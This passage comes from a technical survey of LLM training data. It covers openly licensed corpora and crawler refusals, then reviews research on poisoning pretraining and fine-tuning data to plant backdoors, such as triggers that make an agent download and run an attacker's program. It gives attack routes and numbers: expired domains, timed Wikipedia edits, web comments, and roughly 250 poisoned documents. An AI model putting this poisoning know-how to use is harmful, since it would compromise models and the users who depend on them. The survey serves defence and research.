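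At one trillion tokens, Comma has the highest average of the six models, but only because of the programming tests. On the other nine tests it averages 58.9, while four of the other five models average between 59.7 and 59.9. Programmers commonly release code under open licences, so a corpus of openly licensed text contains a lot of code.

The large deficits are on HellaSwag and PIQA, which test knowledge of everyday life. Kandpal and colleagues cite evidence that HellaSwag scores depend heavily on personal blogs, tutorials and pages about hobbies and sports. Few people who write such pages think to put an open licence on them, so the Common Pile probably contains little of this text.

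The rival models also differ from Comma in design and training. To isolate the effect of the data, the team trained identical 1.7-billion-parameter models on 28 billion tokens from each of several corpora. Comma's mixture beat three earlier openly licensed corpora on every test. It tied with FineWeb on school science (38.0 each) and scored slightly higher on MMLU (29.5 to 29.1), but much lower on HellaSwag (39.9 to 48.2) and PIQA (65.8 to 73.4).

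The mixture includes openly licensed practice sets for particular tasks. Some come from Flan, the collection in which the Olmo team found many leaked test questions. Kandpal and colleagues dropped one benchmark from this comparison because its questions were in the training data. They also trained a model without any of the practice sets, and only the HellaSwag score fell noticeably, from 39.9 to 37.6. Leakage therefore probably explains little of Comma's performance.

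These results show that licensed text can match unlicensed text at the scale of 2023, but they leave open whether it can at today's scale. Qwen3 8B, a model of about the same size trained on 36 trillion tokens, averaged 71.3 on the same eleven tests. Training on that many tokens from the filtered Common Pile would take nearly 80 passes through it.

### More open text, mostly in other languages

Common Corpus is older and larger than the Common Pile, and was still growing in 2026. *Under the Influence* (2026), a study of how single documents affect a model, describes it as two trillion tokens in many languages. Kandpal and colleagues criticised an earlier version for including OpenAlex and for not keeping full licence information for every document, so there seems to be a trade-off here between size and careful checking.

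Other teams have concentrated on one language. *The German Commons* (Gienapp, 2025) gathers 155 billion tokens of German from 41 sources. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (van Oort, Brinkkemper and colleagues, 2026) includes 36 billion tokens of Dutch that no other training corpus contained, along with 207 billion of English and 232 billion of code taken from existing collections and checked again. Reusing collections saves work, but an error in a shared source then spreads to several corpora.

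The supply is growing. About half of the Common Pile dates from 2020 or later, leaving aside a few sources without reliable dates.

### Leaving out only the sites that object

A less drastic policy is to use web text but exclude sites that refuse crawlers. Many sites use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers which pages they may fetch. Common Crawl obeys the file as it stands at the time of each crawl, so its archive still holds pages from sites that have since refused.

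Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, removed every such site from FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational web pages, using the refusals in force in January 2025. This removed 8 percent of the tokens. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, with and without the refusing sites. The average over ten general tests was 42.8 without them and 42.5 with them. The gap comes entirely from one test, Winogrande, on which both models scored close to guessing, so the result is best read as no difference. Removing another 1,158 news publishers gave an average of 42.6.

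The models trained without the refusing sites did worse in narrower areas: facts from tables and lists, false statements written to deceive language models, and medicine. Fan and colleagues took a model trained on 1.6 trillion tokens without the refusing sites and trained it on another 100 billion. Adding back medical sites that had refused raised its score on a test of biomedical research from 61.4 to 63.0, and on a test of health and science claims from 44.5 to 46.9. In a shorter run, the biomedical research score didn't improve.

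The general scores held up partly because other sites republish the missing text. Before the removal, 0.35 percent of documents shared a run of 50 words or word pieces with a New York Times article, and 0.27 percent still did afterwards. This is unwelcome for a builder worried about tampering, because the newspaper's own copy is gone and the remaining copies are on sites whose owners could have changed them.

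### Which sites refuse

Refusals matter more because they are spread unevenly. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, checked 3,668 news outlets rated by the website Media Bias/Fact Check. Of those rated high for factual reporting, 55 percent blocked OpenAI's training crawler, compared with 8 percent of those rated mixed and 4 percent of those rated low. Fifty-eight percent of politically neutral outlets blocked it, compared with 20 percent of left-leaning outlets and 4 percent of right-leaning ones.

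Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also looked for a change in FineWeb. The share of tokens from outlets rated high for factual reporting fell from 0.46 percent in 2020 to 0.26 percent in 2025. They judged a site's political balance by whether registered Democrats or Republicans had shared its links on Twitter. Sites with a strongly one-sided audience supplied 27.7 percent of tokens in 2020 and 31.0 percent in 2025. Elsewhere the paper gives much larger increases for such sites between the periods before and after 2023, 55 percent on the left and 44 percent on the right, so the size of the shift is uncertain. They don't claim that sites refusing crawlers caused the shift. OpenAI didn't announce that sites could block its crawler until August 2023, and part of the change since 2020 may well have come before that.

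A quality classifier would not have revealed the problem, because the share of FineWeb text that scored as educational rose from an average of 8.3 percent before 2022 to 9.7 percent since.

### Paying for access

A developer can also pay publishers to use their text. Some newspapers, including *The Wall Street Journal* and *Le Monde*, have licensing agreements with OpenAI and admit its crawlers but block those of other AI companies.

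Few data-licensing prices are public. Before selling shares in 2024, Reddit disclosed data-licensing contracts worth $203 million in total over two to three years. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that year that its owner, News Corp, could receive more than $250 million from OpenAI over five years, partly as credits for OpenAI's products. That sum covers more than training, because the agreement also lets OpenAI show the articles to users.

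A 2025 lawsuit settlement provides a price per book. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries, or about $3,000 for each of nearly half a million books. If a book has 100,000 words, that is a little over two cents per token, so a trillion tokens would cost more than $20 billion. This is only a rough guide to licensing costs, because the settlement compensated authors for past copying and gave Anthropic no licence for future training.

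Purchased text is usually a small addition to the training data. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes Soofi S, whose makers licensed a commercial archive, Genios, which supplied 1.3 percent of the tokens in the first phase of training. They published statistics about the archive but not its text, because they did not have the right to redistribute it. Text that comes directly from a publisher has passed through fewer intermediaries than a web copy, but outsiders can't inspect it for tampering.

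### What a small pool costs in repetition

A builder who excludes sources and can't buy replacements has to train on the remaining data more than once. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) measured how much this repetition hurts performance, using more than 400 training runs on models of up to 9 billion parameters. Their largest model, trained for four passes over 44 billion tokens, ended with a loss only 0.5 percent higher than one trained for a single pass over 178 billion.

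They summarised the results in a formula for effective data, the amount of fresh text that would be equally useful:

$$D' = U + U R^{*}\left(1 - e^{-R/R^{*}}\right)$$

*U* is the number of unique tokens, and *R* is the number of repeats, which is one less than the number of passes. *R*\* is a constant, estimated at about 15. The formula adds up the contributions of the repeats, each worth about 6 percent less than the one before.

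Suppose a team has one trillion tokens and goes through them eight times, so *R* = 7. Then *e*<sup>−7/15</sup> is 0.627, and

$$D' = 1 + 15 \times (1 - 0.627) \approx 6.6 \text{ trillion}$$

The team trains on eight trillion tokens and gets the benefit of 6.6 trillion. The eighth pass adds about 0.65 trillion. More passes cannot raise the effective total above 16 trillion, which is less than half of what Qwen3 8B trained on.

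The formula is too optimistic in one respect, because it assumes that extra passes never do harm. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, found that about a quarter of their repeated runs ended with a higher loss than a single pass over the same text. They propose measuring the damage directly, as the extra loss compared with the same amount of fresh text:

$$\Delta L = 0.0203\, z^{1.07}, \qquad z = \frac{(R_p - 1)\,N}{U}$$

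Here *R<sub>p</sub>* is the number of passes, *N* the number of parameters and *U* the number of unique tokens, with the loss in bits per byte. The damage therefore grows with model size. For eight passes over a trillion tokens, the formula gives less than 0.001 for a model the size of Comma and about 0.08 for one with 500 billion parameters. Both figures are long extrapolations, since the formula comes from runs with models of at most 361 million parameters. Separate runs with models of up to 2 billion parameters show the same trend. With a fixed pool of a billion tokens, the best number of passes fell from about 15 at 127 million parameters to 4 at 2 billion.

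A small data source can be repeated more times when it is mixed with other data. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, trained over 2,000 models on a small source, such as 50 million tokens of German, mixed with plentiful English web text. The best results on German came with up to 15 or 20 passes over the German text. They attribute this to the fresh English, which keeps the model learning and delays when it starts to memorise the German.

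The limit varies with the model and the mixture. In *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, Wang and Kanamori (2026) drew 80 percent of their training text from the small source. With a 520-million-parameter model and a collection of mathematical text, eight passes gave a clearly lower loss than sixteen and needed half the training. In *InfoLaw*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared two 850-million-parameter models and found that repeating the best 5 percent of web pages about 16 times gave a worse final result than repeating them about 10 times.

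Developers who train only on openly licensed text benefit less from the mixture effect, because it depends on a large supply of fresh text, which usually comes from the open web. Patents could provide that supply in the Common Pile, but they are poor training text. When Sedova and colleagues varied how strictly they filtered for quality, training on the best 10 percent of documents gave a lower loss than making many more passes over the best 1 percent (2.33 compared with 2.80 after 30 billion tokens). Loosening a licence rule to admit more sources might help in a similar way, though they didn't test that.

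### Open to use and open to edit

The licence checks were designed to catch people who release other people's work under an open licence. They don't stop an attacker who writes their own poisoned text, because the attacker owns the copyright and can validly license that text.

The sources with the clearest open licences are often ones that anyone can write to. Wikis, Stack Exchange, GitHub discussions and the Ubuntu software project's chat channels supplied about 30 percent of Comma's tokens. Moderators correct many bad contributions, but the corrections don't always reach the corpus. Kandpal and colleagues took the latest version of each Wikipedia page in March 2025, including any false edits live at the time. An attacker who knows the schedule can time an edit to be included. Their GitHub data contains each comment as first posted, without later edits.

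Because the pool of openly licensed text is small, any poisoned or machine-written text in it counts for more. Comma's training made six passes over Wikipedia in one trillion tokens, while Olmo 3's made about 0.7 passes in 5.9 trillion. A single Wikipedia article therefore made up about fifty times as large a share of Comma's training as of Olmo 3's.

Some of the checks help against tampering, although the team didn't intend them to. A newly created website would not be among the thousand largest domains that people reviewed, and a stranger can't easily add a video to a hand-picked channel. These sources are safer because somebody chose them individually and few people can add to them. A builder could apply the same procedure to unlicensed sites.

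A licence doesn't guarantee a human author either. Kandpal and colleagues excluded datasets labelled as model-written, but the forum posts and news articles they collected in late 2024 may include text written with a chatbot. Paying a publisher doesn't rule this out, since the right to use its archive doesn't depend on how the articles were written, and it may start printing AI-written articles after the contract is signed.

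The date of a text is better evidence of whether it was machine-written or meant to poison a model. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes a corpus of 3.1 billion words of Polish from before 1918, with a public table that gives the year, library and basis of the rights for each document. No author in it used a language model or was trying to influence one. However, a model trained only on this text would have no information about the past century, and old books do little to prepare a model for modern tests. Training on the Common Pile used one pass over the books from before 1929 and six over the research papers in peS2o.

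## How many poisoned documents it takes

A ceiling on a distrusted source, such as the 10 percent limit on code in the toy example, limits that source's share of the training text. This helps against poisoning if the harm depends on the share of text that is poisoned. If the harm depends on the number of poisoned documents, even a tiny share can contain enough of them. The difference matters more as corpora grow, because an attacker who needs a fixed share has to write more text, while one who needs a fixed number of documents does not.

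### The assumption of a fixed share

Earlier research mostly measured poisoning as a share of the training data. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) assumed an attacker who controlled 0.1 percent of the training tokens. They trained models with about 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, then turned them into chatbots using clean data. Three of their four attacks were backdoors, in which a trigger made the model produce gibberish, repeat the contents of its prompt, or comply with harmful requests. The fourth had no trigger and was meant to make the model favour certain products or repeat certain factual errors with every user.

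Three of the four attacks still had a measurable effect after the chatbot training. The exception was the backdoor for harmful requests, which the safety training seems to have overwritten. The gibberish attack also worked when only 0.001 percent of the pretraining data, or a million tokens, was poisoned.

To show that 0.1 percent was realistic, Zhang and colleagues cited an estimate that an attacker could alter 6.5 percent of Wikipedia just before the site's regular snapshots. Wikipedia made up 4.3 percent of an earlier Olmo corpus, so the attacker could have altered about 0.27 percent of that corpus. In Olmo 3, where encyclopaedic text is only 0.04 percent of the mixture, the same calculation gives less than 0.003 percent. That share is about a hundred times smaller, but it still amounts to about 160 million tokens, enough for 160,000 documents of a thousand tokens each.

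These experiments could not show whether the percentage or the absolute amount of poisoned text matters, because every model trained on the same amount of text, so 0.1 percent was always 100 million tokens.

### 72 models and a fixed number of documents

In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and several other institutions published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. To separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share of the training data, they kept the number fixed while increasing the amount of clean text.

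The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb for getting the best model from a given amount of compute. They also trained the two smaller models on half as much text and on twice as much, which makes eight combinations of model and corpus. For each combination, they tested 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents placed at random positions in the corpus. They trained each version three times with different random seeds, for 72 models.

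The attack was the gibberish backdoor, in which each poisoned document contained the start of an ordinary text, then the trigger, then random tokens. Researchers can test for gibberish during pretraining, but they can test for a backdoor that makes the model comply with harmful requests only after the model has learned to refuse them.

The team tested each model by having it continue 300 unseen texts, with and without the trigger, and comparing the perplexity of the continuations. They counted a backdoor as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, which is roughly where the text becomes noticeably worse.

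The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents. It succeeded with 250 at every model size, and the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. With 500, the backdoor also appeared at about the same stage of training in all the models.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so their share of the largest training run was

$$\frac{250 \times 1{,}680}{260 \text{ billion}} = \frac{420{,}000}{260{,}000{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.00016\%$$

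The table extends this to a corpus of 15 trillion tokens. The last column shows how many documents an attacker would need if the share had to stay as high as it was for the smallest model.

| Training run | Tokens | Share of 250 documents | Documents needed to keep the share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 250 |
| 13 billion parameters | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 5,400 |
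| Hypothetical large corpus | 15 trillion | 0.0000028% | about 312,000 |

In the hypothetical corpus, one token in 36 million would be poisoned. The experiment supports a constant number of poisoned documents only up to the second row of the table.

The main comparison also increases model size and the amount of training text together. Larger models tend to learn from fewer examples, which could have hidden a diluting effect of the extra clean text. The runs with half and twice as much text are a better test because they keep the model the same, and the number of poisoned documents determined the outcome there too. But those runs cover only a fourfold range of corpus sizes and only the two smallest models.

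### Other behaviours and other mixtures

Souly and colleagues repeated the test with a backdoor that makes the model switch from English to German. To save compute, they continued training from published intermediate versions of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. They varied the share of poisoned text from 0.1 to 5 percent. The attack success rate depended mainly on how many poisoned texts the model had seen, whatever their share.

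The concentration of poisoned texts made some difference. A model processes text in batches and adjusts its parameters after each one. When more of a batch was poisoned, the attack needed more poisoned texts in total, possibly because the model has to make a certain number of separate adjustments. In practice, poisoned texts from the web would be scattered thinly through the corpus, and an attack seems to need fewer of them that way.

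The amount of clean text before the poison made little difference. The experiments started from versions of Pythia saved about a quarter of the way, halfway and almost all the way through training. In each case, four fully poisoned batches, about 4,100 texts in total, were enough for a high success rate. The figure of 250 therefore doesn't hold for every behaviour and every way of training.

Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, gave similar results. The team taught Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present, and the number of poisoned examples needed barely changed as the training set grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. For the language switch in GPT-3.5 Turbo, success passed 80 percent with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the training set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The number needed also depended on the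 learning rate, which sets how large each adjustment to the model is. Raising the learning rate sixteenfold cut the number from 90 to 20.

Ordinary tests would have missed these backdoors. On seven benchmarks, a poisoned Pythia model scored within one percentage point of the clean one.

### Clean training after the poison

Training on clean text after the poison weakens a backdoor, but slowly. When Souly's team trained poisoned Pythia models on clean text for at least another 1,700 batches, the backdoor's success rate fell faster or slower depending on how the poison had been mixed in. In another test, five of Pythia's 143,000 training batches were poisoned, with about a thousand batches left, and the backdoor still worked part of the time when training ended. Its success rate fell roughly logarithmically, so each further drop took longer than the one before.

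Training directly against the behaviour worked much better. When the team fine-tuned a poisoned Pythia model on 2,000 examples of German questions with English answers, the attack's success rate fell almost to zero. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples brought it below 30 percent. This was an easy case because the researchers knew which behaviour to remove. A developer who doesn't know that a backdoor exists could remove it only by luck. The researchers don't claim that their backdoors would survive realistic post-training. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, a gibberish backdoor survived post-training, but a backdoor for harmful requests did not.

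### Why clean text may fail to dilute the poison

A likely reason is that clean text without the trigger does not train the model to respond to the trigger differently, however much of that text there is.

Clean text can even strengthen a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with 8 billion parameters on 5,000 lists of numbers written by a copy of the same model that had been instructed to answer in German. The lists contained no German, but a model can pick up a trait from the output of a copy of itself, even when the text is unrelated to the trait. Every request for a list contained the same trigger. After this training, the model never answered ordinary questions in German. The researchers then trained it on the same lists plus 100,000 similar ones without the trigger or the instruction, and it answered in German 72 percent of the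 time when the trigger was present. Training for longer on the 5,000 lists alone did not have this effect.

Their explanation is a simple regression. Suppose the model learns how strongly to favour German as

$$\text{German} = a \cdot \text{(number task)} + b \cdot \text{(trigger)}$$

where each bracket is 1 if that feature is present and 0 if not. The poisoned examples always have both features, so they show only that *a* + *b* = 1. The model may credit the number task, which has no effect on ordinary questions. The clean examples have the number task but no German, which shows that *a* = 0 and leaves *b* = 1. The trigger then works on any question.

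The effect was strongest when the clean examples closely resembled the poisoned ones, and unrelated instruction data did not produce it. It may therefore be rare in pretraining, where most text looks nothing like a given poisoned document. But it is a good reason not to rely on testing a suspicious source separately from the clean data, since the same 5,000 examples looked harmless until the researchers mixed the two.

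Clarke's team also found that poisoning needs a minimum number of examples, and *SilentCall* (2026) measures such a threshold more clearly. It reports 161 fine-tuning runs meant to make a 4-billion-parameter agent secretly call an outside program. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached 90 percent success, even when those examples made up nearly half the data. Success became common at about 1,000 poisoned examples. However, the number of clean examples varied only about fourfold, so this is a weaker test of dilution than the hundredfold range Souly and colleagues used in fine-tuning.

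### A harder target: making an agent run a command

A backdoor in an agent could do more damage than one that produces gibberish. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to make an agent download and run an attacker's program on the user's computer. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1 percent was poison. They then turned each model into a command-line agent, which carries out requests by writing commands for the computer to run. This post-training used only clean data and had three stages: training on example answers, training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks.

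The researchers compared two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to place somewhere the agent would read it. The other was a type of file path that might appear in a user's request anyway. They also compared poison that imitated conversations with poison that stated the link between trigger and command in ordinary prose. The prose worked much better. With the file-path trigger and the largest model, prose poison succeeded on 92.7 percent of requests, compared with 3.2 percent for the imitation conversations.

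For each of about 1,000 requests, the team generated 32 answers and counted the request as a success if any of them contained the malicious command. The table shows the results for the prose poison after all post-training, averaged over three runs, with the range in brackets.

| Parameters | Ordinary trigger, 32 tries | Ordinary trigger, one try | Rare trigger, 32 tries | Rare trigger, one try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
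| 0.6 billion | 13.1% (0.5–30.6) | 0.7% | 2.1% (0.0–3.6) | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% (24.4–83.5) | 10.9% | 4.0% (0.3–9.4) | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% (87.9–96.7) | 50.9% | 10.5% (3.8–20.0) | 1.8% |

The measure makes sense from the attacker's point of view, since a deployed agent may meet the trigger many times and a single success can be enough. But it makes a weak backdoor look stronger. If a backdoor works with probability *p* on each try, the chance of at least one hit in 32 independent tries is

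$$1 - (1-p)^{32}$$

which is 27 percent for *p* = 1 percent. For the largest model and the rare trigger, *p* = 1.8 percent would give 44 percent, but the measured figure was 10.5. The hits must therefore be concentrated in some requests and some training runs, while the backdoor rarely or never works in others.

Post-training did not remove the backdoor. For the largest model and the ordinary trigger, the success rate was 92.0 percent after the first stage of post-training and 92.7 percent after the last. Before post-training it averaged 30.2 percent, because the model had not yet learned the format of agent conversations. Testing the pretrained model would therefore have underestimated the danger. Models trained without poison never produced the command.

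Larger models were more vulnerable with both triggers. All three sizes were trained on the same amount of clean and poisoned text, so the corpus does not explain the difference. But the ranges for the two smaller models are very wide, and three sizes are weak evidence of a trend.

### Less poison, and a much weaker backdoor

Hu and colleagues also tried smaller amounts of poison. Each row below shows a single run with the rare trigger, and only the first setting had repeat runs:

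| Parameters | Training tokens | Poisoned documents | Share of tokens | Success in 32 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 100 billion | about 500,000 | 0.1% | 20.0% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 50,000 | 0.01% | 0.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 2,500 | 0.0005% | 1.4% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 50,000 | 0.025% | 20.8% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 250 | 0.0001% | 0.0% |
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 50,000 | 0.07% | 0.6% |
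| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 2,500 | 0.003% | 0.1% |
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 250 | 0.0003% | 0.0% |

The 1.4 percent result at 2,500 documents has attracted attention because the share is so small. In that test, 14 of 1,000 requests produced at least one hit, and only about 22 of 32,000 answers contained the command. The same requests without the trigger produced no hits, so the effect is probably real but very weak. The result with twenty times as many documents was lower, which the researchers attribute to chance.

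The fall from 20.0 percent is probably somewhat exaggerated too, because that figure comes from the most successful of three runs at the full rate, and the three averaged 10.5 percent.

Neither the share nor the number of poisoned documents explains the table well. Three runs had 50,000 poisoned documents, and the one with the middle share did far better than the other two. It also did better than the same model did on average with ten times as many. There was only one run at each of the lower rates, so the effects of share, number and model size can't be separated from luck.

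For the more dangerous ordinary trigger, the 4-billion-parameter model had no hits with 250 poisoned documents and a 92.7 percent hit rate with about 500,000. The team tested no amounts in between. The two smaller models ended with no hits at 2,500 documents.

### Comparing gibberish with a command

The two studies are compatible, but they support different conclusions. Souly's team showed that a near-constant number of documents is enough to plant simple behaviours. The agent's behaviour is harder to plant because the model has to reproduce an exact command in a format it learns only later. It also has to do this after three stages of clean post-training. The behaviour weakened sharply as the poisoning rate fell, and none of the five runs with 250 documents had any hits.

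The agent study's documents were about 200 tokens each, so all 2,500 contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 in Souly's 250. Roughly the same amount of poisoned text produced a fully working gibberish backdoor in Souly's study but 22 hits in 32,000 answers in the agent study.

The harder behaviour may still depend on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the corpus, with a much higher threshold. To find out, researchers would have to keep that number fixed, vary the amount of clean text and repeat each run several times. The agent study's runs with less poison changed the model size along with the corpus, and the team did not repeat them.

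### When the share does matter

Clean text can still limit what a model learns from other text in the mix. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed web text with short biographies of 320,000 invented people, each with five facts such as a birth date and an employer. When biographies made up 20 percent of the training text, a model with 70 million parameters learned almost none of the facts, even after seeing each biography about 3,000 times. It began to learn them once the share rose above 30 percent.

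They attribute this to the model's limited capacity. Training reduces the average loss, so a small model uses its capacity on whatever reduces the loss most. When 1.6 million facts about invented people make up a small share of the training data, learning them reduces the loss too little for the model to use its capacity on them. A larger model has more capacity, so it can learn them at a lower share.

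A backdoor is a single rule, so it takes up very little of a model's capacity, which is probably why so few documents can plant one. Changing thousands of unrelated facts is more like learning the biographies, and an attacker who wants to do that may well need to poison a substantial share of the corpus.

The share also matters for general quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a controlled fraction ε of the training tokens and measured the relative increase in perplexity on clean text, Δ. It roughly followed a power law:

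$$\Delta \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

The exponent *a* varied with model size and the stage of training. If *a* were 1, doubling the clean text would roughly halve the damage from a small amount of corrupted text. Adding clean text is therefore a reasonable response to random junk, even though it doesn't work against a simple backdoor.

### Poison that never contains the planted response

In all the pretraining backdoors so far, the poisoned documents contained an example or a description of the unwanted behaviour, so a builder who knew what to look for could search for it. *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) showed that a model can learn a response that appears nowhere in its training text. The researchers had a benign purpose, which was to let dataset owners tell whether somebody had trained a model on their data.

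The owner picks a secret prompt and a random secret response, and then computes how training on that pair would change a model's parameters. An optimisation program searches for other text that would push the parameters in nearly the same direction. It maximises the cosine similarity between the two changes:

$$\cos\big(\nabla_\theta L_{\text{secret}},\ \nabla_\theta L_{\text{poison}}\big)$$

Here ∇<sub>θ</sub>*L* is the gradient, which shows how the loss on a text changes with each parameter. A cosine of 1 means that training on the poison moves the parameters in the same direction as training on the secret would.

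Bouaziz's team trained models with 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion parameters on 5 or 10 billion tokens, less than 0.005 percent of them poisoned. They checked how often the tokens of the secret response were among the model's 20 most likely predictions. A random token would be among them about once in 2,500 cases. For the largest model, the probability of matching the secrets so well by chance was below 10<sup>−55</sup>. This result is overwhelming evidence that the model learned something from the poison, but ranking the right tokens in the top 20 is easier than producing the whole response. Benchmark scores were about the same as without the poison.

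The method has serious limits as an attack. The attacker needs to know the model's architecture and tokenizer, and must first train a similar model. The resulting text is an obvious jumble of words, and an ordinary quality classifier rated every poisoned text as low quality. The experiments didn't vary the corpus size while holding the number of poisoned texts fixed, so they don't show whether the number of poisoned texts or their share of the corpus matters. For now, indirect poisoning mainly shows that searching a corpus for a forbidden response can't prove that a model won't learn it.

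### Consequences for choosing sources

Adding clean sources is a poor defence against the simple gibberish backdoor. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant it regardless of how much clean text surrounded them, but 100 were not. Filtering out 60 percent of the 250 would therefore have stopped the attack, while doubling the clean text would not. An attacker can respond to filtering by posting more poison, though this takes effort. Graf and colleagues estimate that poison in a web comment has a 0.13 percent chance of reaching a corpus, so getting 250 documents in would take comments on about 190,000 pages.

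Limits on distrusted sources should cap the number of tokens taken from them as well as their share of the mixture. Suppose a source contains 100 billion tokens, 1,000 of its documents are poisoned, and a team limits it to 1 percent of the mixture. A training run of one trillion tokens would use a tenth of the source and include about 100 of the poisoned documents. A run of ten trillion tokens would use the whole source and include all 1,000. Capping the source at 10 billion tokens would keep the expected number of poisoned documents at 100 in both runs.

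Repeating a source may make this worse. The Common Pile repeats Wikipedia six times. If a source repeated that often contained 42 poisoned documents, the model would train on poisoned text 252 times. Souly's team didn't test whether repeated copies work as well as different documents. But Bouaziz and colleagues inserted their poisoned texts more than once and the attack still worked, so it would be unwise to assume repetition is harmless.

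The effect of poison fades slowly under clean training, which is a reason to use the least trusted sources early and the most trusted ones late. This ordering would give modest protection at best, and nobody has tested it in a full training pipeline. Hu and colleagues note that their pipeline had no midtraining stage, and that it is unknown whether poison persists differently with one.

The largest gap in this evidence is scale. The biggest model in these pretraining experiments had 13 billion parameters and trained on 260 billion tokens, while a corpus of 15 trillion tokens is 58 times as large. Souly's models also saw at most 40 tokens per parameter, compared with about 4,500 for Qwen3 8B. The number of poisoned documents needed might stay nearly constant at that scale, or the extra clean text might start to raise it. Hu's team expects frontier models to be at least as vulnerable as its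 own because vulnerability rose with size, but its largest model had only 4 billion parameters.

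## Can text posted in web comments reach a corpus?

In the poisoning experiments so far, the researchers put the poison into the training data themselves. An outsider has to get it there without knowing which pages a crawler will fetch or which ones the filters will keep. How hard this is depends on the source.

### Expired domains and timed edits

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, found two kinds of source that were easy to poison. The first was datasets published as lists of web addresses, mostly of captioned images, which each user then downloads. Some of the domains will have expired, and whoever buys one controls what later users download from it. At 2023 prices, $60 was enough to control 0.01 percent of the roughly 400 million images in LAION-400M.

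The team bought six expired domains for each of ten datasets, served no images from them and logged the requests. It counted more than 800 downloads that it could have poisoned. It also replaced 1,000 images in its own copy of LAION-400M and trained an image model on that copy. The model mislabelled the target image in 60 percent of cases. The team looked for signs that anyone had already used this attack and found none.

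The second source was Wikipedia. Editors usually revert vandalism quickly, but training sets use periodic snapshots of the site, and a snapshot keeps whatever was live when it reached the article. Carlini's team made no edits, but estimated from public editing records that an attacker could alter 6.5 percent of the English Wikipedia in this way. The estimate ignores the site's limits on rapid editing, so the real figure is probably lower. Of 35 other language editions, 22 were easier to poison than the English one.

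Both problems have fairly simple fixes. After the team contacted the maintainers, six of the datasets began publishing a cryptographic hash of each image, a short code computed from the file that no longer matches if the file changes. The most popular download program can now check these hashes. The check also rejects images with harmless changes, such as resizing. In one dataset of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online but only 1.1 million matched their original hash. For Wikipedia, the researchers proposed visiting articles in random order, or holding each snapshot for a day and applying the moderators' corrections before release. They notified Wikipedia but don't report that it changed its procedure.

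These fixes do little for a corpus made from Common Crawl because, as Carlini and colleagues point out, the web as a whole has no trusted original to compare a page with and no moderators to correct a snapshot.

### From the comment box to the corpus

Many web pages let strangers add text below the article. Graf and colleagues estimated how often such text would end up in a corpus built like Olmo 3's. They split the probability into three factors, each conditional on the one before:

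$$P(\text{include}) = P(\text{injectable}) \times P(\text{captured}) \times P(\text{not filtered})$$

A page is injectable if a stranger can add text to it. The text is captured if it remains after the extraction program converts the page to plain text. To reach the corpus, it must also pass the filters.

To measure the first factor, the team scanned 181,857 pages from a late-2025 Common Crawl archive and found comments on 3.4 percent of them. To measure the other two, it replaced the comments in saved copies of pages with questions and answers averaging 38 words, then ran the pages through the extraction program and filters used for Olmo 3. The last column below applies the measured rates to a million crawled pages.

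| Stage | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| Crawled pages | | 1,000,000 |
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| Comment survives extraction | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| Rule-based filters | 28.8% | 7,000 |
| English filter | 40.4% | 2,800 |
| Quality classifier | 47.1% | 1,300 |

The three filters together pass 5.5 percent, and the whole chain passes about 0.13 percent. Removing duplicate documents made no difference in this sample.

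Most of the losses probably have little to do with the poison. The English filter, for example, removes pages in other languages whatever their comments contain. The team also had a language model revise the planted comments over several rounds, with feedback on which had got through, but survival did not rise significantly. This may be because the filters assess whole pages, and 38 words barely change a long one. If so, a stricter page filter would remove poisoned comments only by removing the articles above them.

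### Why advertisements fail as a route

Advertising networks also let strangers put content on other people's pages, and they reach far more pages than comment sections do. Graf's team examined over a million advertising slots on 330,567 crawled pages and found no advertising text. About 93 percent of the slots were empty placeholders. Advertisements appear only when a browser runs the page's code, and Common Crawl saves pages without running it.

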